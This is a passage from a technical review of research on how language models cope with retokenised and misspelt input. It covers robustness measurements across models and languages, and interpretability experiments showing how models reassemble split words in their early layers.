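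All of these runs used one small model and one set of training data, so a larger model could give different results. But labels in the prompt are not enough by themselves. Zheng and colleagues also gave the base models "Question" and "Answer" labels, and the models' answers were still garbled.

They propose that both kinds of model recover the meaning of retokenised text but treat it as misspelt. A base model continues in the same style and misspells its own words, while an instruction-tuned model replies in normal English. To check this, they gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B two tests based on 500 common words.

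In one test, the models had to repeat a word given as single characters and correct any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the other, they had to say which of two words was misspelt. One was a misspelling in canonical tokens, and the other was the correct word split into single characters. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, which Zheng and colleagues treat as guessing.

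The result for the base model fits their explanation well. The instruction-tuned model's 55.8% is less clear. With 500 questions, guessing would give a score that far from 50% only about once in a hundred tests, so the model may have had a slight ability to tell the two apart. A model can repeat a word from its spelling alone, so this test can't establish that it recovers the meaning. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gives better evidence from inside the network. It found that Gemma, Qwen and Llama models recover whole words from random fragments in much the same way as from single characters.

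### What changes during pretraining

If base models already understand retokenised text, they must learn to do so during pretraining, when they learn to continue text. Jain and colleagues tracked how this ability developed in OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published intermediate versions saved during pretraining.

The first experiment tested whether the model could use a retokenised passage to predict the same passage in canonical tokens. The prompt stated that the two texts were identical. Without the retokenised copy, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 8% (an average −ln(probability) of about 2.5 per token). With the copy, this rose to about 94% (an average of about 0.06). The copy helped more as pretraining progressed. To use it, the model must have connected strings of fragments with the whole tokens that spell the same text.

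Jain and colleagues also compared hidden states at the last token of programming prompts. For each layer, they subtracted the canonical prompt's hidden state from that of a retokenised prompt. They then measured the average and variance of these differences over many tokenisations. The average shows whether retokenisation shifts the hidden state in a consistent direction, and the variance shows how much this shift varies between tokenisations.

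Both measures shrank considerably during pretraining but did not reach zero. The exception was layer 32, the last layer examined, where the average difference grew. The step from layer 31 to layer 32 in this model contains no attention or feed-forward layer. It only normalises the hidden state, dividing the vector by a measure of its size and rescaling each entry with a learned weight. This can enlarge a difference without adding any information about the tokenisation, so the growth does not show that the network separates the versions again just before it produces output.

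The same caution applies to the shrinking in the other layers. The differences could shrink because the hidden states themselves become smaller during training. A measure that ignores vector length, such as cosine similarity, would help to rule this out.

The model's behaviour is consistent with the evidence from its hidden states. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, OLMo-2-7B's success with canonical and retokenised prompts rose together during pretraining, then jumped at supervised fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues conclude that robustness grows with general competence rather than as a separate skill. Their conclusion is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' results if pretraining teaches a model to read the fragments and fine-tuning teaches it to reply normally.

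### Languages other than English

Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether the English results extend to other languages. They compared canonical tokenisation with random and character-level tokenisation across six tasks and 27 languages, including English.

| Model | Canonical accuracy | Relative loss, random | Relative loss, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
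| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses here were about twice those in the English tests of Zheng and colleagues, which averaged 12.3% and 20.6%. Both studies used the same instruction-tuned model, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Ghosh and Jyothi call Qwen the most robust of the three models, which is true for character-level tokens, but Gemma lost slightly less under random tokenisation.

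As the tokens became smaller, accuracy fell less in English than in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. In English, Qwen stayed close to the accuracy it had with canonical tokens. Zheng and colleagues separately found only small drops in Chinese. With character-level tokens, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 77.8% to 74.2% on an exam set and from 78.8% to 76.8% on maths problems. A Chinese word usually has only one or two characters, so splitting it into single characters changes less than it does in English.

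Ghosh and Jyothi attribute much of the variation to fragmentation, measured as the number of tokens per word in the canonical version. They used logistic regression to predict whether the model would answer individual science questions correctly with non-canonical tokens, based on fragmentation and whether it answered correctly with canonical tokens. In English, the coefficient for fragmentation was −1.11, so one extra token per word would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(−1.11), or 0.33. One extra token per word is a large difference in English, and a tenth of a token would multiply the odds by only 0.89.

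The coefficient was −0.97 in Chinese but only −0.15 in Italian and −0.14 in Basque, where an extra token per word would lower the odds by about an eighth. Fragmentation alone can't explain the differences between languages, because heavily fragmented languages often have little training text too, and Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they did not separate the two factors.

The link is hard to test in languages that a tokeniser already splits into very short pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and several similar languages out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokeniser leaves so little to retokenise. For example, random tokenisation lowered Qwen's score on Bengali science questions by 5.1 points, compared with 11.8 for Gemma, whose tokeniser keeps Bengali in longer pieces.

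Retokenised text is usually longer, and the extra length alone could cause the losses. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science test with tokenisations at most 5% longer or shorter than the canonical one. They report that the gap largely persists. The slightly longer tokenisations lowered accuracy in 23 of 24 languages, so longer input is not the only cause. But the average fall was only 2.8 points, less than half the fall that full random tokenisation caused in even the least affected model on this test. Tokenisations this close in length to the canonical one often split the text in mostly the same places, so the smaller loss could be due to either the shorter input or the fewer changes.

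Larger models were somewhat more robust. On MLQA, which tests answering questions from a passage, the relative loss under random tokenisation was 14.6% for Qwen3-4B, 12.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version. On two multiple-choice tests, the 4-billion-parameter model often failed to answer with a single letter as instructed. On one of them, it scored only 25.9% with canonical tokens and did better after retokenisation, which would imply a robustness above 100% if taken at face value. Testers should therefore check that a model can do the task before measuring its robustness.

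The effect also appears in a task that requires no written answer. Ghosh and Jyothi used each model's final hidden state to represent a sentence and searched for its translation among sentences in another language. Canonical tokens gave the best matches in all three models. Retokenisation worsened matches most for Thai, while results for Chinese, Japanese and Korean were generally more stable.

### Do written answers suffer more than multiple-choice?

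Zheng and colleagues found that all three of their models kept more of their accuracy when writing their own answers than on multiple-choice tests. The models wrote in canonical tokens even when the question was retokenised, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer answers help because the model can rely increasingly on its own canonical tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi instead report that short-answer tasks are more sensitive than multiple-choice tasks.

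Guessing accounts for part of the disagreement. Random guessing would score 25% on all four multiple-choice tests used by Ghosh and Jyothi. The next table shows their average results under random tokenisation, with the multiple-choice scores corrected for guessing. The corrected figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages over languages.

| Model | Loss, short answers | Loss, multiple-choice | Loss, multiple-choice, above guessing |
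|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 23% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11% | 9% | 14% |

After the correction, Llama and Gemma lose more on multiple-choice tests than on short-answer ones, as Zheng and colleagues found, and only Qwen still loses slightly more on short answers. Gemma's results did not fit the claim well even before the correction, since with character-level tokens it lost about 23% on the multiple-choice tests and 17% on the short-answer ones.

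The choice of tests probably explains some of the rest. Ghosh and Jyothi used only two short-answer tasks, MLQA and the MGSM maths problems. MLQA answers are short phrases copied from a passage, so the model writes very little normal text that could help it. Zheng and colleagues used nine tests, including TriviaQA, where a model can often answer from memory after recognising a few words of the question.

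In English too, splitting the same text into different tokens can lower scores more on maths than on multiple-choice questions. When Zheng and colleagues tested a Qwen model with random tokenisation, it lost 7% of its score on GSM8K, a maths test, and 2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The Llama model they tested lost less on GSM8K (14%) than on ARC-Challenge (19%).

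Qwen's MGSM scores may also reflect something besides mathematical ability. With canonical tokens, the three Qwen3 sizes scored between 44.3% and 45.9%, although the largest has more than three times as many parameters as the smallest. A limit on answer length, or a program that fails to extract the result from the answer, could keep all three scores at the same level, and retokenisation might make such problems more frequent. A fair comparison would give the same model the same questions in both formats.

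### Trying several tokenisations of one problem

If different tokenisations lead to different answers, one of them may produce a correct answer when the canonical one doesn't. Jain and colleagues measured this with pass@retok(k), the probability that at least one of k tokenisations of a prompt leads to a correct solution. They turned off random sampling of output tokens, so all variation came from the input.

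For each problem they ran the canonical tokenisation and 150 others, 30 at each of five strengths. At the lowest strength, the program reconsidered each token with a probability of 20%, and at the highest it reconsidered all of them. If c of n runs are correct, then

pass@retok(k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose 3 of the 151 runs solve a problem. A single random run then succeeds 2% of the time, but a set of ten includes at least one success 19% of the time.

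With the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B, pass@retok rose with k on HumanEval, on GSM8K, and on a version of GSM8K where the model writes a program to compute the answer. Retokenising the prompt led the model to solutions it missed with the canonical prompt. On HumanEval, these included solutions to some problems that it never solved from the canonical prompt, even when its output tokens were chosen at random. These successes can be rare and fragile. For five HumanEval problems that Jain and colleagues examined more closely, only 20 of 1,280 tokenisations led to a correct program.

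They then looked for more successful tokenisations by starting from the 20 and applying the tokeniser's merges one at a time, keeping each merge only if the model still solved the problem. This produced 459 more for three of the problems and none for the other two. The process never reached the canonical tokenisation with the model still solving the problem.

Retokenisation is a worse way to get correct programs than temperature sampling, the usual method, which keeps the canonical prompt and lets the model choose its output tokens partly at random. Temperature sampling solved more HumanEval problems for the same number of attempts, and its shorter prompts took less compute to process. Both methods also need a way to identify the correct attempt, such as the unit tests that come with HumanEval. On multiple-choice questions, solving a question at least once in several attempts means little,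 because repeated guessing soon includes the right letter.

Typos also outperformed retokenisation on HumanEval. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that typos add variety by changing the words as well as the tokens. Another possible reason is that their typos were milder. The typos appeared only in the task description, changed one letter in each selected token, and lengthened the prompt less than retokenisation did.

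The gap between temperature sampling and retokenisation was small for Qwen3-8B and much larger for Gemma and for Pythia, an older family of open models. The models are only partly invariant to retokenisation. If they were exactly invariant, all 151 runs of a problem would succeed or fail together, and pass@retok would not rise with k. Successive versions of OLMo-2-7B indicate that models acquire this partial invariance through training.

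## Checking inside the model how split words are put back together

If a model still answers correctly after a tester has split its words, it must be combining information from the pieces somewhere in its layers. The resulting hidden states are often close to those the unsplit words would produce, though Jain and colleagues found that they don't match exactly. Researchers have traced how models combine the pieces by translating hidden states into words and by intervening in the network while it runs.

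### One word in two pieces

Suppose a tester splits the word "poor" into the tokens "po" and "or" before giving it to a model. The model first looks up each token's vector in a table. At this point, the vector for "or" is the same as it would be if "error" were split into "err" and "or".

Attention then adds a vector derived from "po" to the hidden state at "or", so that state contains information about both pieces, but only as a sum of vectors.

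Adding the vectors for a word's pieces is not enough to identify the word. Replacing "or" with "st" turns "poor" into "post" and "moor" into "most", and the two changes in meaning are unrelated. If the model only added vectors, the replacement would change the hidden state in the same way in both cases. The model therefore needs a step in which the effect of one piece depends on the other.

The feed-forward layer can do this because it contains a non-linear function. Let a be the strength of the signal from "po" and b the strength of the signal from "or", each either 0 or 1. A neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 if both pieces are present and 0 otherwise. The layer can then add a vector specific to "poor". Real models probably don't have one such neuron for each word, but the example shows why the feed-forward layer is needed as well as attention.

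All of this happens at "or", because the hidden state at "po" can't depend on a later token. Most of the experiments therefore examine the last piece of the word.

### The inner lexicon

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models have an inner lexicon, a store of known words larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. In this account, attention first gathers the pieces of a split word at its last token, and the feed-forward layers then retrieve the word. Earlier researchers had described detokenisation, the reassembly of split words, from particular cases, such as neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which the tokeniser had split in two.

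Kaplan and colleagues mainly used decoding, which translates a hidden state into a word. A model normally does this only after its last layer, by comparing the hidden state with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison at earlier layers and usually shows which token the model will predict next. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to identify the word the model was processing, so they compared the hidden states with the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

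In one study, researchers split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into two to five pieces, such as "ca / ts". Each word followed 100 tokens of its original context. At layer 15 of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the vector closest to the hidden state at the last piece was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. For 93.2% of the words, this happened in at least one layer. The share fell in later layers, possibly because the hidden state was changing to represent the next token.

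This method doesn't work for words without their own token, because the table has no vector to compare. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model express it in text. The prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the hidden state in place of X. Llama2-7B wrote out the right word in 64% of cases with hidden states from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with hidden states from every layer. Those words may be missing from the inner lexicon, or the model may represent them in a form that it can't read back at its input.

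The model's hidden states also differ between real words and plausible nonwords. Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 multi-token words and made nonwords by swapping tokens between them, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. They classified each hidden state by the four most similar ones in a labelled set. At layer 13, this separated words from nonwords with 89% accuracy. At the second-to-last token of longer words, accuracy was at most 61%, so most of the signal appears only once the word is complete.

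To test whether the feed-forward layers supply the word, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat / ing". They decoded what each feed-forward layer added at "ing" and cancelled the additions that matched "eating". About 5% of the layers made such additions. Cancelling them reduced the share of words that could be decoded from the hidden states from 85% to 18%. Cancelling the same number of random additions had little or no effect.

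That result is partly circular because the same kind of decoding was used both to choose the additions and to measure the damage. A second experiment avoids this problem by scoring Llama2-7B's answers when it completes sentences about the capitals of countries.

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Country name split in two | 88% |
| Split, with random feed-forward additions cancelled | 74% |
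| Split, with the additions matching the country cancelled | 41% |

Cancelling random additions already lowers the score by 14 points, probably because the feed-forward layers also help the model recall facts. The further 33-point fall is good evidence that the model needs the rebuilt country name.

Kaplan and colleagues also compared attention weights. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attended much more to the token before it than a single-token word did. In later layers it attended less. This pattern fits their account of gathering followed by retrieval, though attention weights alone don't show what information was transferred.

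They called the lexicon "soft" because, unlike a printed dictionary with one entry per word, it can combine several vectors to represent a word, and more than one layer can supply that representation.

### Reading attention from the weights

Researchers can partly predict a model's attention to the right pieces from its weights, without running the model on any text. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) did this for the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

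In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. For each head, the score that determines how much weight token i gives to an earlier token j is

(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ,

where the matrix W and the vector b come from the head's learned weights. (The formula leaves out a division that adjusts the size of the vectors.) Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. The term eᵢ W eⱼᵀ depends only on which two tokens are involved, so it measures their affinity wherever they appear.

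Kamoda and colleagues calculated this affinity between "iens" and all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" ranked first and "Al" second, which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top-ranked tokens included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The head therefore links tokens that often occur together, whether or not they belong to one word.

They then tested whether affinity predicts which token pairs are common in a large collection of web text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Head 7 averaged 0.88 over all second tokens, while the other heads ranged from 0.29 to 0.81.

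The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. Combined with affinity, they direct attention to tokens that are both close and related, as detokenisation requires. But a whole word such as "Jackson" doesn't need to be joined to the token before it, as "iens" does. Kamoda and colleagues do not explain how the model turns this attention off for complete words. Their analysis also stops before the feed-forward layer, where the pieces would combine.

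### When a split succeeds and when it fails

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the whole process with experiments on Llama2-7B. They began with 8,933 English words that have their own token, so that the hidden state of the unsplit word could serve as a reference. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between this reference and the hidden state at the last piece of the split word, both taken from layer 30. They number layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.

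Some splits of a word work much better than others. The examples below come from the words with the largest differences between their best and worst splits.

| Word | Best split | Canonicity | Worst split | Canonicity | Likeliest next token after the worst split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh / own | 0.96 | show / n | 0.29 | "ights" |
| median | med / ian | 0.92 | media / n | 0.26 | "ation" |
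| gender | g / ender | 0.98 | ge / nder | 0.36 | "8" |
| cried | c / ried | 0.92 | cr / ied | 0.29 | "ie" |

When "shown" is split into "show / n", the model appears to treat the "n" as the start of a new word, such as "nights". When "median" is split into "media / n", it appears to treat the "n" as the start of "nation". To a person, "show / n" looks more sensible than "sh / own" because it keeps the verb whole, but a tester can't assume that a split at a meaningful boundary is easier for a model.

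Canonicity also predicts whether splitting a word changes the model's most likely next token. That token stayed the same 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, but only 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

Steger and colleagues report a distance instead of a similarity. They scale both hidden states to length 1 and measure the distance between them, which equals √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine similarity. A canonicity of 0.95 therefore corresponds to a distance of 0.32, and a canonicity of 0.48 to 1.02.

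### Copying one component's output into another run

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find which part of the network produced the high similarity at layer 30, since the similarity alone doesn't show this. In this method, the researcher runs the model on one input and saves the output of a single component, such as the attention part of one layer. The researcher then runs the model on a second input, replacing that component's output with the saved one and letting the remaining layers run as usual. If the second run now produces the result of the first, the saved output contained information that matters for that result.

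They applied this to pairs of split words in which one split succeeds and the other fails. In 6,409 pairs, the words share their last piece, as in "po / or", which succeeds with a canonicity of 0.91, and "err / or", which fails with 0.48. The vector for the last piece is identical in both words, so the difference must come from what attention brings from the first piece. In the other 6,254 pairs, the words share their first piece, as in "fo / lder" (0.94) and "fo / od" (0.51). Here attention brings nearly the same information in both runs, so the difference must come from how the model combines it with the last piece.

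The result of each copy is the share of the gap that it closes:

(patched − failed) / (successful − failed).

Similarity is measured against the unsplit form of the word whose split succeeded, which is "poor" for the pair "po / or" and "err / or". Copying the layer-1 attention output from the successful split into the other one raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69 across pairs that share a last piece. The successful splits scored 0.91, so the copy closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44), or 53%, of the gap. No other single component in any layer had as large an effect on these pairs. The most effective feed-forward layer, layer 2, closed 28% of it.

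For pairs with a shared first piece, copying the layer-1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap. This is unsurprising because the two outputs were already almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Copying the layer-1 feed-forward output closed 53%. The two figures of 53% come from different sets of pairs and can't be added. In each set, nearly half the gap remains after the best single copy, so other components contribute too.

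The copies also changed the model's predictions. The next table shows how often the model's most likely next token was the same as for the unsplit word.

| Condition | Attention output copied, shared last piece | Feed-forward output copied, shared first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Failed split, no copy | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Copy from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Copy from the successful split | 27.6% | 26.8% |
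| Successful split, no copy | 60.4% | 64.0% |

Copying from an unrelated word made almost no difference, so the improvement does not come merely from disturbing the failed run. To check whether early attention has the same effect between ordinary words, Busigin and Pinter also copied the layer-1 attention output between phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", whose words need no rejoining. This closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

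Three attention heads account for most of the effect at layer 1. Copying all three closes 39% of the gap, although one closes 17% on its own and the other two only 7% together. The effect comes from the content they transfer rather than how much weight they give to the first piece. The vector they add points only very slightly towards the whole word's vector (average cosine similarity 0.053). Attention therefore adds a weak signal that depends on the first piece, rather than a complete representation of the word, and the feed-forward layer builds on that signal.

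### Stored entries or gradual combination

Kaplan and colleagues described the process as retrieval, which suggests that the feed-forward weights already store the word and the pieces only select it. In the strictest version of this idea, each stored word has a key and a value. If the pieces match the key for "poor", the layer outputs the value for "poor", and otherwise it outputs nothing. If this version is right, the word should appear abruptly.

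Busigin and Pinter looked for such a jump. They multiplied the output of the layer-1 feed-forward layer by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal factor of 1, and then declined. They found no threshold at which the word suddenly appeared. They conclude that the layer transforms its input continuously and does not look up discrete entries.

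The smooth curve is evidence against a system in which a word is either found or not found, but weaker evidence than they suggest, because they scaled the output after the layer had finished its computation. Even if the layer had looked up a fixed vector for "poor", adding half of that vector would still move the hidden state part of the way, and canonicity could rise just as smoothly. A more direct test would weaken the attention signal before it enters the feed-forward layer and check whether the output changes suddenly.

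Kaplan and colleagues' soft lexicon also allows for several partial contributions to one word, so the "retrieval" and "composition" accounts are closer than their names suggest. In both, attention brings the pieces together and the feed-forward layers then combine them. The accounts differ on whether anything those layers hold counts as a word entry.

### Longer words and other models

Most retokenised words have more than two pieces. In Llama2-7B, Busigin and Pinter copied the whole hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. This happened by layer 2 for words in two pieces, layer 5 for three pieces and layer 6 for six pieces. Beyond three pieces, each extra piece therefore delays this point by less than one layer on average.

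Longer words need few extra layers partly because the middle pieces pass information along. In "ant / ic / ipa / tion", the last piece can attend directly to "ant", but it can also use information that "ic" and "ipa" have picked up from "ant". To measure this, the researchers replaced the middle pieces' hidden states in successful splits with those from a failed split with the same middle pieces, such as "part / ic / ipa / tion". The original and replacement states could differ only in what the middle pieces had gathered from the first piece. At the layer with the largest effect, canonicity fell by 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

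The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, which belong to eight families and have between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. Their depth varied with how the model represents token order. Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, add a separate vector for each position number. Rotary encoding, which Llama uses, makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention scores of distant tokens.

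| Position encoding | Models | Layer that closes 80% of the gap, two pieces | Same, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1 to 3 | 5 to 6 |
| ALiBi | 1 (BLOOM-7B1) | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5 to 10 | 11 to 17 |

Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head can find the preceding token in one step if attention has direct access to distances, but must first convert absolute positions into distances. All five models with learned absolute positions use GPT-2's tokeniser, but GPT-J-6B is the only rotary model that does. Only its result can therefore separate the effect of position encoding from that of the tokeniser. GPT-J-6B finished fastest of all the models, at layer 1, which supports their explanation, though one model is limited evidence.

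These results also limit what the weight analysis by Kamoda and colleagues can explain. In the two larger versions of GPT-2 that Busigin and Pinter tested, copying the hidden state after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, and the figure did not reach 80% until layer 7. If the smallest GPT-2 works similarly, attention in its first layer can pick out the right pieces, but nearly all of the rebuilding happens in later layers.

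### Predicting a failed split

Because the process is mostly over after a few layers, a tester might detect a failure long before the model writes its answer. Busigin and Pinter ranked the splits by canonicity and took the top and bottom fifths as successes and failures. At an early layer, they averaged the hidden states of each group and calculated

d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / |μ_success − μ_failure|,

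where μ is a group's average. To score a new split, they measured how far its hidden state extends in the direction d.

In Llama2-7B, a direction fitted to hidden states from layer 2 separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words. A separate direction fitted for words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. The direction learned from isolated words also worked on different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

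The test excluded the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify, so the method would make more mistakes on all the splits in a text than these figures imply. The method also predicts canonicity, not whether the model answers a question correctly, and the model can still answer correctly when an unimportant word is lost.

### Words that never had a token of their own

The experiments by Busigin and Pinter cover only words that have their own token, because the comparison needs a hidden state for the unsplit word. Rare words, technical terms and many names are always split into several tokens, and detokenisation probably matters most for them. The measure could also count some successfully reassembled words as failures. A hidden state might represent the meaning of "error" well enough for later layers to use without pointing in the same direction as the hidden state for the single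 token.

Decoding hidden states gives some evidence of how models rejoin words that don't have their own token. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to words from 14 languages, mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The name "Layla" is split into "L / ay / la". They could decode "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" after the first layer, and the full name from the hidden state at "la" at the fifth. They saw the same gradual joining from the left in languages from English to Gujarati.

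Mehta and colleagues conclude that a model's inner lexicon contains parts of words as well as whole ones. This fits the role of the middle pieces in Llama2-7B. But they decode hidden states without altering them, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model needs "Lay" to reach "Layla", or which components join the pieces.

The layer at which a word seems complete also depends on the method used to detect it, so a claim that a model rebuilds words "by layer 5" is incomplete without the method. For Llama2-7B, that layer is 2 with patching, 5 to 7 with Patchscopes and 15 with the nearest vector in the input table. These results come from different types of word, but the methods also have different requirements. Patching requires only that the hidden state contain enough information for the remaining layers to finish rebuilding the word. The nearest-vector method requires the hidden state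 to resemble the word's own entry in the table, which may happen only later or never.

### Recovering words from single letters

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* measured how rebuilding words relates to scores on ordinary question sets, which none of the studies above did. It used character-level tokenisation and tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on four multiple-choice sets.

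The researchers decoded the hidden state at every letter in a given layer and kept the five closest tokens for each. Let T be the set of different tokens in the canonical tokenisation of the question, and P the set of all tokens decoded at that layer. The word recovery score is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|,

the share of canonical tokens that appear among the decoded ones. "What is natural gas?" has five canonical tokens if each word and the question mark is one. If decoding finds all but "natural", the score is 4/5, or 80%.

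The question has 20 characters including spaces, and a match at any position counts, so the method has up to 100 attempts to find those five tokens. The researchers repeated the analysis, counting a token only if they decoded it from one of its own letters. The scores fell slightly, but the pattern across layers stayed the same.

Gemma recovered most words in its early layers. Qwen and Llama recovered only about a quarter of them there, and the share rose sharply in the middle and later layers.

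To check whether the model uses the recovered words, the researchers removed them. If h is the hidden state at one of a word's letters and w is the word's token vector, the operation is

h ← h − (h · w) w.

When w has length 1, this deletes exactly the part of h that points along w. For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The researchers did this at every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers, but hardly at all when it began late.

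For Qwen and Llama, the few words recovered early therefore seem to matter more than the many that become readable later. But removal that starts earlier also continues through more layers. A repeat of the experiment could limit removal to a few layers at a time and, as a control, remove the direction of an unrelated word.

A further experiment blocked attention between the letters of a word but still let them attend to the rest of the text. Blocking this attention from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy much more than starting from later layers. Blocking it in only the first five layers also lowered the recovery scores of all three models.

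The effect is clearest when the question "What is the capital of France?" is split into single letters. Normally the model gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. When the six letters of "France" could not attend to one another, that probability fell to 18%, with Rome at 17%, Berlin at 12% and Madrid at 7%. The model still had the information that the answer was a capital city, but had lost most of the information about which country. "Paris" stayed narrowly ahead, perhaps because later positions could still draw information from some of the letters directly.

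### Does recovery explain robustness?

The results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, do not show that models that recover more words lose less accuracy. They should lose less if rebuilding words is what makes a model robust. The first version of the study decoded hidden states with the output table, and the revised version used the input table.

| Model | Canonical accuracy | Loss with single letters | Tokens recovered, revised version | Tokens recovered, first version |
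|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 points | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 2.3 points | 53.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 35.8 points | 69.9% | 72.2% |

In the revised figures, Llama recovers more tokens than Qwen but loses about 16 times as many points. In the first version, the two recover almost equal shares, which doesn't explain the difference in points lost either. Gemma recovers nearly all tokens and still loses slightly more points than Qwen.

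The score may be part of the problem, since Qwen's result falls by 21 points when the decoding uses a different table, even though the model is unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B has separate tables for input and output, and its hidden states may represent words in a form that does not closely match either one. Qwen's recovery also falls from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for tokens of five or more characters, while Llama's falls only from 89% to 72%. Long words usually carry much of a question's content, so it would be surprising if Qwen answered 93% of the questions correctly without identifying most of those words in some form.

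The table also gives each model's highest score in any layer, including late layers, where the removal experiment suggests that recovery contributes little. The researchers reply that early recovery tracks robustness, at least within a model family, and they added smaller models to show this. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5 loses 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. Gemma-2 loses 33.7 points with 2 billion parameters and 3.5 with 9 billion. In both families, the larger models recover more words in their early layers.

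This is consistent with their explanation, but it is based on only three models in one family and two in the other. Larger models are also better at most tasks, so size could improve both early recovery and accuracy without one causing the other. The removal and blocking experiments are stronger evidence that recovery matters, because they change the hidden states or the attention within a single model.

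Early recovery doesn't explain the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B either, since both recover about a quarter of the words early. Size alone doesn't explain it, because Qwen2.5-3B is about as large as the Llama model but loses only 6.7 points, while Llama loses 35.8. Mistral-7B recovers words much as Qwen2.5-7B does but loses 58.4 points, leaving it at 25.1%, about what guessing among four options would give.

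The researchers found that two design features do not explain the differences between model families. One is whether a model uses the same table for input and output. The other is Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can attend.

Some models may rebuild the words but fail at a later step, for example by continuing in single letters or by not choosing an option. Asking each model to write out the question normally before answering would help distinguish these failures from a failure to rebuild the words.

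## Checking inside the model how misspelt words are recognised

When a tester splits "young" into "y / oung", the two tokens still spell the word, and the model only has to join them. The tokeniser splits the typo "youneg" into "you / neg", which doesn't spell a word, so the model also has to infer which word the writer meant.

Both the form of a misspelt word (its remaining letters and their order) and its context can help a model recognise it. In "The young swan lfet the lake", the letters l, f, e and t suggest "left" or "felt", and the context favours "left" because a swan is more likely to leave a lake than to feel it. Researchers can separate the two kinds of evidence by damaging one and keeping the other intact. Sperduti and Moreo's test of BERT measured the use of context, because it hid the ambiguous word and supplied only the candidates.

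A model may also answer correctly without recognising the misspelt word, if the rest of the question provides enough context. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model corrected the spelling internally.

### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked for individual neurons that help models handle typos. They gave models a dictionary definition and asked for the word, so "a young swan" should produce "cygnet". For each model, they started with 62,643 definitions from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and kept the 5,000 that it answered correctly with the most confidence (1,000 for the Llama 3 family). Every model therefore scored 100% on its own typo-free set.

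They then inserted a random letter or digit into the token that most influenced the answer. An insertion keeps all the original letters in order, so this test doesn't cover missing letters. One typo lowered accuracy to 69% in Llama-3.2-1B and 86% in Gemma 2 2B, but only to 96% in Qwen2.5-32B.

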